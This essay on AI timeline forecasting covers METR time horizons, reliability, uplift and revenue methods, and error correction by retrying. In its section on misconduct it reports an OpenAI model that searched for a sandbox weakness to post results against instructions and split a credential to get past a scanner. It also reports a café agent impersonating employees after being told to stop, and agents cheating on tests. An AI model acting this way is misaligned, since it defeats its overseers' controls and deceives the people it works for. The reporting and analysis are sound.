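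On METR's original trend, agents would reach a 50% horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. If the best agents had a 50% horizon of about 40 hours in November 2026 and it doubles every 3.6 months, they will reach one month in mid-2027. On METR's curve with a slope of 0.8, they will reach one month at 80% success in spring 2028 and at 99% around the start of 2030. If the horizon instead doubles every 7 months, the three dates become early 2028, mid-2029 and the end of 2032. An 80% requirement at the slower pace would therefore be met only about six months before a 99% requirement at the faster one.

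Errors in the measured horizons matter much less than this, because they shift the date by only a few doubling times or less. When METR tried a range of reasonable curves on Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2, which amounts to two to four months at the recent pace. Noise in the human times probably also exaggerates the reliability gap. METR very roughly estimates that removing this noise would lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%, which would shorten the delay between 50% and 80% success by almost three months.

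Differences between fields can affect the date as much as a strict success rate does. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer work that depends on vision than for software, partly because the models perceive images poorly. If horizons for this work double at the same pace as for software, they are 19 to 24 months behind. Agentic superintelligence covers virtually all tasks, so its date also depends on the fields that are behind.

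### Fixed gaps, widening gaps and accelerating trends

If the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons stays fixed, a stricter reliability requirement delays the forecast date only once. A forecaster who has already added nine months for 80% success doesn't need to add another nine the following year just because agents still fail.

If the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon grows, the delay depends on how long the required task is. Suppose the 50% horizon is 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, while the 80% horizon is 8 hours and doubles every 4.5 months, as it did between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Requiring 80% reliability then delays one-month tasks by 12 months and one-year tasks (about 2,000 working hours) by 15 or 16 months. If the 80% horizon doubled only every seven months, the delay would be almost two years for one-month tasks and almost three years for one-year tasks.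 METR's data fit a roughly constant ratio better, so a one-time shift is the better default for software tasks.

The gap between benchmarks and real work can shift a date in the same way, by about 18 months if Naam's factor of 33 is right. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates a much smaller gap, with horizons on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and says the gap is not growing rapidly. A gap of that size would shift the date by only four to six months. OpenAI's figures for October suggest a larger factor than Redwood Research's even at 50% success, though part of that factor comes from comparing times measured on outsiders with times measured on insiders.

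All these delays shrink if progress accelerates. METR thinks there is a good argument that an AI able to do everything people can do would have an infinite time horizon, so horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially. Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months and a 50% horizon of 40 hours. For a one-year task, requiring 80% success then adds a little over four months instead of eight, and requiring 99% adds about a year instead of two and a half. After three years, the horizons at every success rate would become infinite on the same day. That last result isn't a literal prediction, but it shows that a forecaster who expects strong acceleration has little reason to worry about a fixed reliability gap.

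### How the AI Futures Project used time horizons

The AI Futures Model originally used METR's measurements to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. Each forecaster chose the 80% horizon that an AI would need to replace a company's software engineers. The model related horizons to effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. It then found the effective compute needed for the required horizon and simulated when the leading company would reach that level, accounting for any help from AI along the way.

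These forecasts therefore already contained a reliability requirement. An 80% horizon of one year normally goes with a 50% horizon of four to six years, so adding the nine months from the table to a date the model produced this way would count the requirement twice. Someone who thinks the milestone needs 99% success could add the time between reaching 80% and reaching 99%, which is 16 to 27 months at the recent pace.

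In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut his required 80% horizon from three years to one and shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Lifland shortened his doubling-time estimate to 4.5 months. The AI Futures Project's reasons for the faster pace included the steeper trend on METR's enlarged task set and the results of new models. Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

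A simple extrapolation suggests that Kokotajlo's change to the doubling time mattered about three times as much as the change to the required horizon. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about an hour, which is 12.6 doublings short of three working years. Those doublings take nearly six years at 5.5 months each, and a little over four years at 4 months each. Cutting the requirement to one year saves another six months. Even with both changes, this extrapolation reaches the Automated Coder only in late 2029. Kokotajlo's median was more than a year earlier because the model lets AI speed up AI research and lets the growth of horizons accelerate.

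By August the group thought the method had "huge weaknesses", including uncertainty about which horizon an Automated Coder needs. METR had raised a similar problem in January. All its tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months require collaboration. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or do the whole job alone, and METR has no tasks that could test which is true.

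The group also objected that people disagree strongly about how much the growth of horizons will accelerate. METR reported that the first Automated Coder could move from 2028 to 2050 in the AI Futures Model by changing only the parameter that sets how much harder or easier each successive doubling is. That 22-year shift is about ten times the delay from requiring 99% success instead of 80% at the recent pace of horizon growth.

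### Forecasting from coding speed and revenue

In August the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. It gives the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1x means no help, so the simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2x in August 2026, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20x. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. That gives a date of May 2028.

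This method needs no separate success rate, because failures already reduce uplift, for example through the time engineers spend repairing an agent's code. At 20x uplift, an hour of an engineer's work would take three minutes, including any checking and repairs, and few agents that needed close supervision could achieve that.

The inputs are uncertain, though. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly the lowest plausible uplift, based on a METR study that found between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR believes those figures are too low. Its *Progress Report* (2026) explains that some developers declined to take part, or kept certain work out of the study, because they expected AI to speed that work up. Anthropic's staff reported a higher average of 4x in an April survey. The same calculation gives May 2029 if uplift in August was 1.2x, and autumn 2027 if it was 4x.

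The estimated pace of growth is based largely on Anthropic's surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Uplift minus 1 therefore doubled about every two months, or every three and a half months after correcting for Claude Mythos Preview being ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. The two surveys are not very comparable, because the earlier figure is a median among especially heavy users of Claude Code and the later one is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

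One reader of the August update raised a more basic objection in the comments. Speed-up measures how much AI adds to the work of engineers, but the Automated Coder has to work without them. If agents did 95% of all coding instantly and engineers still had to do the other 5%, uplift would be exactly 20x, the level Kokotajlo chose, yet a company that fired its engineers couldn't get that 5% done. The full model simply assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task, and it has a parameter for how long the last few take to automate. Reliability on those last tasks could decide the date, and a trend in average speed-up is weak evidence about that reliability.

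The revenue method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue as its models improve. So far, annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each forecaster guesses what revenue the company would have when it first achieves an Automated Coder. Revenue is easier to measure than uplift, and it reflects what customers think of agents after seeing them fail. But it depends on profit margins and how much computing power a company uses to serve customers, and customers pay for supervised agents too.

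### The dates in August 2026

The table shows each forecaster's dates for the Automated Coder. The August columns, from Lifland and colleagues, give the dates by which each forecaster put the chance of its arrival at 10%, 50% and 90%.

| Forecaster | Median before April | Median in April | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
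| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| Halstead | None | None | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |

The August dates assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible. Lifland and colleagues explain that the group moved its forecasts earlier again in November, mainly because of evidence that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic.

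Methods based on horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is some evidence for those dates, but the methods are not independent, because each sets only the capability level an Automated Coder needs and the same model then predicts when AI will reach it. The forecasters also chose the inputs themselves. They say they tried not to look at the results while doing so, though Lifland had already seen the simple uplift model's output, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

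Lifland and Halstead put their own forecasts later than their model's results. Lifland allowed for unnoticed flaws in the model and for shortages of training data. An earlier model's estimate for a slightly stronger milestone was December 2028, while his own median was 2030. He now thinks 2030 was the better estimate. Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which he lowered to 60%.

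The forecasts also differ greatly in how long a delay from limited reliability they allow for. Lifland gives a 10% chance that the Automated Coder arrives after October 2070, while Kokotajlo gives the same chance that it arrives after April 2030. Evidence that agents will stay unreliable for another five years should therefore change Kokotajlo's forecast much more than Lifland's.

### When slow progress should change a forecast

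Slow progress in reliability should make a forecast later only if it is slower than the forecast assumed. Someone who expects the 80% horizon to double every seven months should move the date earlier on learning that it doubles every four and a half months, even if the 50% horizon is growing faster. The gap between the two horizons would be widening, but agents would be getting reliable sooner than that person expected.

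*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a good example because it made many measurable predictions, which two of its writers later checked. It described a scenario in which AI progresses from fully automated coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put measurable progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August, with more data, the estimate was 70 to 90%.

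Dividing the number of months between the scenario's publication and an event by the pace gives the adjusted number of months. In the scenario, coding is fully automated at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication in April 2025. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, which moves full automation to the end of 2027. At 75%, it falls in the summer of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in later years, which moved the February estimate to mid-2028.

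That was still earlier than Kokotajlo's own median at the time, 2029, so for him, progress at two-thirds of the scenario's speed was a reason to expect automated coding sooner. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that when they published the scenario, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. Critics are right that reality has fallen behind *AI 2027*, but that alone doesn't show that those medians were too early.

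Whether the 80% time horizon has grown faster or slower than predicted depends on which prediction is used. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that it had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their April 2025 model, adjusted to the scenario's speed. It had grown at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph they originally shared, which contained an error. β-redex, in tdo's thread, probably took the four-hour prediction for the end of 2025 from that graph.

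The overall grade is a loose guide to reliability because it averages over very different things. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while the best score in mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. The grade also depends on the method of averaging. Averaging over categories of prediction gave the February figure of 65%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75%.

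Other forecasters have moved in different directions on similar evidence. ryan_greenblatt had thought much faster growth possible and found the modest acceleration of 2025 mildly disappointing, though most people had expected less. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) and the general public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main group to expect too much, and what they predicted would happen within six months tended to take six to 18 months. A typical forecast from early 2025 should probably be moved earlier, even after allowing for the mistakes agents still make.

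By the same rule, Naam's evidence counts most against forecasts that assume agents' time horizons on benchmarks carry over to real work. It counts less against forecasts based on how much agents speed up coding, because engineers who report a speed-up have already dealt with the agents' failures on their own projects.

A known weakness can still justify a later date if it has not yet had its full effect on the trend. Halstead suggests that "epistemics and alignment" might be the bottleneck for the Automated Coder. He accepts that the uplift trend should already reflect these problems, because they have held uplift down so far. But if epistemics and alignment improve more slowly than technical skill, and greater skill can't make up for the shortfall, uplift could keep growing at its usual pace for a while and then slow once they become the main constraint.

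## The argument that unreliable agents mean later superintelligence

Many people conclude from agents' failures that superintelligence must be further away than forecasters say. Written out in full, their argument combines four claims:

- Superhuman agents have to complete long projects without supervision and at high success rates.
- Each further cut in failures takes about as much effort as the last.
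- Training on tasks with checkable answers does not remove the main causes of failure.
- Companies hold back agents that misbehave.

A success-rate requirement delays superintelligence only if the required rate is high and agents are slow to reach it. Missing abilities or misconduct by agents could cause a delay even if careless errors disappeared quickly.

### Long projects without supervision

Agentic superintelligence, by definition, includes carrying out long projects unsupervised, so it clearly requires some reliability, though it is uncertain how much. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the requirement should rise with an agent's autonomy. They think coding assistants spread widely despite their mistakes because a person reviews the output before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest might be a useful assistant, but it would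 be unacceptable without that review.

Arvind Narayanan, one of the Princeton researchers behind that study, described the limit in a conference talk, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He said an agent can currently have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working without people, and handling high-stakes situations.

Experiments that give agents a whole job suggest that they are still far from working alone. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) compared several of these experiments in July. On GDPval, an OpenAI test of well-specified tasks from 44 professions, AI graders preferred the human answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. On AA-Briefcase, which asks for a month's work in fields such as product management, the same model scored highest but met all of a task's requirements only about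 3% of the time. This all-or-nothing score is harsh, since an agent that met each of 20 independent requirements 84% of the time would also score about 3%. But a month's work usually does include many things that all have to be right.

The company Andon Labs has put agents in charge of real businesses. At its café in Stockholm, an agent called Mona found electricity and broadband suppliers and manages two baristas over Slack. But it also made up a floor plan for its outdoor seating application and ordered 120 eggs, which the café has no way to cook. To get an alcohol licence, it impersonated an employee of Andon Labs, and after someone told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. In two months, the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000.

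A human manager might also have lost money. Wiblin thinks most new cafés close within a few years, but people don't conclude from this that humans can't run cafés. People often fail at long projects, and economies still get results because institutions limit the damage. Managers review work, banks stop lending, and customers leave firms that serve them badly. Similar arrangements could make up for agents' failures, though they would require extra checking.

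This objection is that the success rate an agent needs to be superhuman depends on how well the best people do on the same project with similar support. The best founders of companies often fail, so a superhuman founder could too, but good payroll clerks are already almost perfect, so a superhuman clerk would also have to be. The required success rate may therefore be lowest on the longest and most ambitious projects, where agents are weakest.

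Human institutions don't transfer perfectly to agents, though. A café owner can dismiss a manager who impersonates a colleague and hire someone with a different character, but an agent replaced with another copy of itself would probably do the same thing.

### The march of nines

In October 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving cars from 2017 to 2022, gave what is probably the best-known account of why reliability improves slowly. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that the work at Tesla had been a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and one that works 99% of the time has two. He said each nine takes the same amount of work.

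Self-driving cars show how long the march can be. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself in 1986. In about 2014, a Waymo car gave Karpathy a perfect drive around Palo Alto, and he thought the technology was nearly ready. Over a decade later, he still considered it far from finished, because companies ran few cars and people in remote centres helped them more than passengers might expect. (He admitted that he didn't know the details of Waymo's operation.)

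Karpathy thinks the same gap between a demonstration and a product exists wherever failure does a lot of damage, including in serious software, where one mistake can leak the personal data of millions of people. Demonstrations can also hide flaws. A journalist at Fortune (2026) asked Claude Code for a text-based business strategy game and got one that looked great, but its logic made no sense.

Stated as a formula, a constant cost per nine means that the failure rate after an amount of effort E is

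f = f₀ × 10^(−E/c)

where f₀ is the failure rate at the start and c is the effort that one nine takes. This is an exponential decline. The march of nines is therefore compatible with METR's exponential trend, and the disagreement is about how long each nine takes.

Karpathy said that Tesla got through two or three nines of reliability in his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months. At that pace, going from 90% to 99.999% would take about seven to ten years. On the failure curves fitted to METR's data, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months, each nine takes 12 to 20 months, so the same improvement would take four to seven years. Karpathy called his own forecast of a decade an intuition, formed over some 15 years of watching AI predictions turn out right or wrong, and did not calculate it this way.

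Even if each nine takes the same effort, later ones can take less time because companies' effort is growing. If a company doubles its effort every year and the first nine takes a year, the second takes seven months and the third takes five. METR's trend already reflects growing investment, so a forecaster who adds this effect to it would count it twice. Nines could also start to take longer. Wiblin expects that by 2030, AI will be using such a large share of the world's chips that companies won't be able to keep expanding their training as fast.

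Kapoor and Narayanan also expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before, but nobody has shown that this holds for agents. The last failures could be harder to remove if they come from rare situations with little in common, or easier if a single weakness, such as forgetting instructions during long runs, causes many of them.

In the interview, Patel suggested reasons why agents might improve faster than self-driving cars have. Much of the work on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which language models already have to some degree. Putting a capable model into a new job might be like taking a working self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Running another copy of a model is also far cheaper than building another car. Karpathy agreed about the cost but wasn't sure how much general ability the models already had,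 since they still made many mistakes.

Another of Patel's comparisons supports Karpathy's view. Patel said that a human driver makes a mistake about every 400,000 miles, or every seven years. If a coding agent made one catastrophic mistake per seven human years of output, its mistakes would come much more often than every seven years, because it writes code constantly. A thousand copies running at human speed would together cause one catastrophe every two and a half days. Agents that do much more work than a person need a lower failure rate per task to keep the total harm the same.

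Still, cars are an extreme case, because a crash can't be undone, while an AI company can throw away a failed experiment. Laboratory research may need only one or two nines of reliability (90% or 99%). Higher reliability matters mainly for hospitals, banks and software that millions of people rely on. The comparison with self-driving is therefore better evidence about when agents will work unsupervised across the economy than about when a company will first build superhuman agents.

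### What Karpathy took back

In the October interview, Karpathy said that agents "just don't work" as substitutes for an employee. Two months later, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026), he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November, and by December agents were writing 80% of it. In a February post quoted by Willison (2026), he said that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", with "a number of asterisks".

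Karpathy reversed his position on whether coding agents are useful, but he did not say that they could work unsupervised. Wiblin and The Decoder therefore overstate the change when they describe it as a complete reversal. His December post, which the newsletter Ramblings of a Software Craftsman reproduces, still called the agents "fallible", and in January he advised people working on code that mattered to "watch them like a hawk". The agents now made fewer simple syntax errors and more conceptual ones. They made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking, asking for clarification or pointing out inconsistencies. A reviewer can easily miss errors like these because the code still runs.

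None of these posts retracts the march of nines, and Karpathy still thought agents' abilities were uneven. In a later talk, summarised in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0, Jagged Intelligence* (Podcast Alpha, 2026), he said models are best at work whose results can be checked. His example was that Claude Opus 4.7 could reorganise a program of 100,000 lines, yet would advise someone who wanted to wash their car to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, leaving the car at home.

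Wiblin's experience does show that steady improvement can have sudden effects. He thinks the chance of an error at each step fell until delegating a well-specified task became faster than doing it oneself. Suppose a task takes a person 30 minutes. Briefing an agent takes one minute, and a failed attempt wastes another 30 minutes of the person's time before they do the task anyway. Delegation then saves time on average only if the agent fails less than about 48% of the time. A modest drop in the failure rate, from 55% to 40%, would be enough for delegation to start saving time.

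"Decade of agents" was wrong by years as a forecast of when supervised agents would become useful for programming, but it has not yet failed if it meant when agents will replace an employee. Evidence from OpenAI's own work suggests that agents still needed help with most half-day tasks in late 2026.

### What training on checkable tasks may leave out

Even if companies could remove careless errors quickly, agents might still lack abilities that long projects require. Patel has made the most detailed case for this, and his view of how soon agents could gain those abilities has changed.

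In June 2025, Patel (2025) argued that models could not learn on the job as people do, and that there was no obvious way to add this ability within the next few years. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) noted that AI companies were spending heavily to teach models particular skills, such as using Excel. He argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI is not close if they won't.

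Patel illustrated the problem with a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the same dinner replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thought the researcher had missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and it makes no sense to build a new training process for every small part of every job. He argued that people are valuable because they can learn such things from a few corrections, and that even one person's job involves a hundred such tasks a day.

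Companies might still teach common skills in advance because that costs less than having every copy learn them separately. Patel accepts this for tools such as web browsers, but he thinks people underestimate how much of a job depends on knowledge specific to one company. His dilemma also leaves out the possibility that training on checkable tasks will itself make agents good at learning.

Patel set out this optimistic case himself in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026). New employees often need six months before they are worth their cost. A model that could keep six months of experience in its context window, the text it can take into account at once, might learn the job without any change to its parameters. Training is inefficient, but a company pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of uses.

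Patel doubts that this will be enough. He argues that fast progress requires a checkable result and the ability to run the same attempt thousands of times from the same starting point. He thinks this partly explains why agents have improved more slowly at using websites than at coding. Software can check whether an online order went through, but Amazon would block a thousand agents that all tried to buy the same thing. Copies of popular websites can solve that problem, but nobody can copy an election or a new business, where the result may take years and no one can go back to see which decision mattered.

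He also cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. Patel thinks this suggests that skill at short tasks doesn't automatically carry over to long ones, though he concedes he may be reading too much into it. The evidence is weak, because companies can also train on long contexts.

The best reply to this argument comes from Wiblin's history of the past year. In late 2025, many people thought that agents would need continual learning, a much better model of the world or some other major advance before they could do significant work. By December, agents had become useful for whole programming projects, and as far as Wiblin could tell, none of those advances had happened. More computing power and reinforcement learning had been enough. He does not think this settles the question, because automatic checks work better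 in programming than in other fields.

The crucial unknown is how far training on checkable tasks improves performance on other tasks. If it helps a lot, companies can continue as they are. If it helps only a little, Wiblin expects superhuman programmers that are still mediocre at running a small business. He complains that no existing evaluation can show whether agents are improving faster at tidy tasks or at messy ones. The agents he reviewed had clearly become better at messy work. In a simulated vending business, for example, models' final balances rose from about $1,000 to about $10,000 in a year, though the simulation's creators think a good human player could make more than $60,000. Performance on METR's judgement tasks also improved within a year, so training probably carries over to some extent.

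Kapoor and Narayanan reach a similar conclusion about training from their measurements. In his talk, Narayanan put the two-year rise in their overall reliability score at only five or ten percentage points. That score has the weaknesses already discussed, but its parts are informative. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models were noticeably better at stating how confident they should be on average and at following rules, but only a little better at giving the same result on repeated runs. On one of the two benchmarks, the newer models were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong.

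The group suspects that companies deliberately trained for the qualities that improved. If so, the others may have improved slowly partly because companies haven't tried as hard to improve them, which would weaken the claim that training can't fix them. Similarly, one OpenAI model forgot its instructions during long runs, but it behaved better for longer after OpenAI trained it to remember them.

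Narayanan doubts that this approach will extend to creativity. He expects AI that improves itself to make large gains in speed and efficiency, which software can measure, but nobody knows how to test creativity well. He also estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result, and he thinks AI has not reduced that part. Reed (2026) likewise argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research would not be enough for superintelligence.

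Kapoor and Narayanan's case rests on more than reliability. *AI as Normal Technology*, their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, rejects scenarios in which AI rapidly becomes far more capable than people. In the talk, Narayanan compared AI with electricity, saying that factories took 40 years to use it well because they had to reorganise around it. He also said that a cure for cancer would need clinical trials lasting 10 to 15 years, no matter how intelligent its inventor was.

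These are good reasons to expect slow effects, but weaker reasons to expect superhuman agents to arrive late, because human experts have to wait for clinical trials too. An agent that designed better drugs and trials than any person would outperform the experts long before its drugs cured anyone. Narayanan himself thinks his framework describes AI's effects correctly unless some discontinuity occurs, such as AI that improves itself, and he hopes reliability will keep improving.

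Patel's position has moved closer to the optimists'. In December 2025, he thought human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years (2030 to 2035). By June 2026, he was describing methods that might achieve a version of it by the end of 2027. In one, an agent works alongside a person for a week. If the person approves of the work, the company trains the original model to make the same predictions as the copy that has had the week's experience. This method needs no automatic check of the result. In another, which he calls dreaming, a model builds simulations of its job and practises in them.

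The two forecasts are consistent, since Patel always expected companies to release early versions before reaching human level. He once saw no obvious way around the obstacle, but there are now several proposed solutions. None has yet been shown to work for the different needs of individual users, so this remains the least predictable part of the argument.

### Misconduct and delayed releases

Some failures have more to do with an agent's conduct than with its ability. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such failures in an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. The model was clearly capable, since it had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry.

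In one case, OpenAI had the model compete in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit them publicly on GitHub. The model was running in a sandbox, a closed environment that was supposed to block outside access. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox and then submitted its results.

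In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions. A scanner blocked the attempt after detecting a login credential, so the model split the credential in two and rejoined the pieces while its program was running. It told the user it was doing this to get past the scanner.

Persistence makes an agent better at long projects, but here it also made the agent more dangerous. This kind of misconduct could therefore grow as agents improve, even while ordinary mistakes become rarer. The evidence on the overall trend is mixed. Rabanser and colleagues found that the newest leading models broke far fewer rules in simulated customer service, but those tasks gave the models much less time and freedom than OpenAI's model had.

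OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It built new tests from the incidents, improved the model's training and added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions and can stop a session. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. By 20 July 2026, the model had been back in limited internal use for several weeks.

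A few months later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to a September 2026 Reuters report. These tests examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

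OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited perhaps a month or two longer than planned for a better model. That delay is shorter than the time METR's time horizons take to double. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of cheating in Gray Swan's public tests of agents, published in December, at under 1% of runs. This shows that a highly capable model can have a low rate of cheating, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI had fixed the problems in GPT-6.1 Astra, because Gray Swan's tests may measure something else.

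The same tests weaken the claim that misconduct delays releases. One model from xAI and one from Google cheated in more than half of runs, yet both were on the market. How long misconduct delays a release seems to depend at least as much on the company's standards as on the agent.

Delaying a model's release doesn't necessarily delay the first superhuman agents, since a company can keep using a model it doesn't sell. But in the case described in OpenAI's July account, the company also stopped its own researchers from using the model. If agents do most of a company's research, a pause like that would also delay the next model.

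### If only some of the claims hold

If misconduct is the only real obstacle, the cases so far suggest delays of weeks or months for each affected model. A serious accident could make these delays much longer, especially if governments intervened. But nothing that happened in 2026 would justify adding years to a forecast.

If superhuman agents need very high success rates and each extra nine of reliability takes the same effort, the delay is longer but still limited. Requiring 99% success instead of 80% would move Kokotajlo's April forecast for the Automated Coder from mid-2028 to between late 2029 and autumn 2030, or less far if progress accelerates. Each additional nine would add a year or more. This requirement would cause a delay of several decades only if agents needed a great many nines or progress slowed sharply.

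Much of that delay disappears if groups of agents can catch each other's mistakes, as human institutions do. At least one agent in the group would still need to be able to recognise a mistake. If none of them has the judgement to choose a good research project, voting won't fix that, even with a hundred agents.

Missing abilities could cause the longest delay, and that delay is also the hardest to estimate. The time horizon trend can't be used to predict when someone will find a way for agents to learn on the job, or whether agents need to. Patel's estimates range from an early version in 2027 to human-level learning in 2035. Taking this obstacle seriously is a reason to give more probability to late dates, but not necessarily to move the most likely date by much.

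It should also lengthen the expected time between milestones. Agents trained on checkable work could replace a company's programmers on schedule and still take many years to outperform the best people at running a business or choosing what to research. A forecaster who correctly predicted when the Automated Coder would arrive could therefore still predict agentic superintelligence far too early.

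## Checking, retrying and dividing work instead of reliable single runs

A system can be more reliable than its parts. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) points out that computers lose and flip single bits all the time, but error correction corrects these errors. If something similar works for agents, an AI company could get near-perfect results from an agent that fails half the time, and a forecaster would have little reason to add a year or more to a timeline for each extra nine of reliability.

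A company could rerun an agent after a failure, let several copies vote on each small step, or have software check the finished result. All of these require a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, which is much easier for some kinds of work than for others.

### Retrying until a checker accepts

A checker is a test, proof assistant, model or person that judges whether an agent's result is correct. Suppose that it never makes a mistake and that every attempt has the same chance p of success, whatever happened on the others. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is then

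1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent with a 50% success rate has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 99.9% chance in ten. Even an agent that succeeds one time in ten has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 44 attempts.

These results depend heavily on the attempts being independent. If an agent always solves half of its tasks and never solves the rest, its success rate stays at 50% however often it tries. Real agents fall between these two cases. GPT-5 always solved about a third of METR's 90-minute to three-hour tasks and never solved another third. If it solves the rest half the time, a single run succeeds 50% of the time, five runs raise that to 66%, and more runs can't raise it past 67%.

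In METR's data, though, "never" means about eight failures in a row. An agent with a 5% chance of success would fail eight times in a row about two-thirds of the time, but would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 attempts. Retrying many times can therefore reveal abilities that an ordinary test misses, if attempts are cheap and the checker is good.

Requiring agents to succeed in four out of four attempts made their horizons about 2.4 times shorter, which roughly indicates how much retrying could change a forecast. If easy and hard tasks are spread evenly around an agent's horizon, accepting one success in four attempts should lengthen the horizon by about the same factor, equal to four or five months of progress at the recent pace. If the attempts were independent, the gain would be equal to nine to eleven months.

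### When the checker makes mistakes

Suppose the checker accepts every right answer but also accepts a share a of the wrong ones, and the agent keeps trying until something passes. The chance that the accepted answer is right is

p / (p + (1 − p) × a)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula, so more attempts can't make up for a bad checker. The table shows how good the checker has to be.

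| Chance that one attempt is right | Checker accepts 10% of wrong answers | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |

Harder tasks need stricter checkers. A checker that accepts one in a hundred wrong answers is good enough for routine work, but if the agent solves a problem only once in a hundred attempts, about half of the accepted answers would be wrong.

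Retrying can do harm. Suppose a firm uses the agent that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the rest, with a checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers. After one attempt per task, 50% of tasks have right answers, 5% have wrong answers that passed, and the firm knows that the other 45% are unfinished. If the firm allows five attempts, wrong answers that passed rise to about 20% of tasks. If it allows fifty, nearly every unsolved task ends with a wrong answer that looks finished. The firm then no longer knows which tasks the agent failed, and the extra attempts haven't solved any more of them.

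Using a second AI model as the checker is cheap but risky if both models miss the same errors. A checker that catches only 45% of an agent's wrong answers raises the share of correct ones, among the answers it accepts, from 50% to about 65%. A different model should do better than another copy of the same one, because different models often fail on different questions. Agents that cheat make checking less reliable, since they may look for wrong answers that the checker will accept.

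### A million steps without an error

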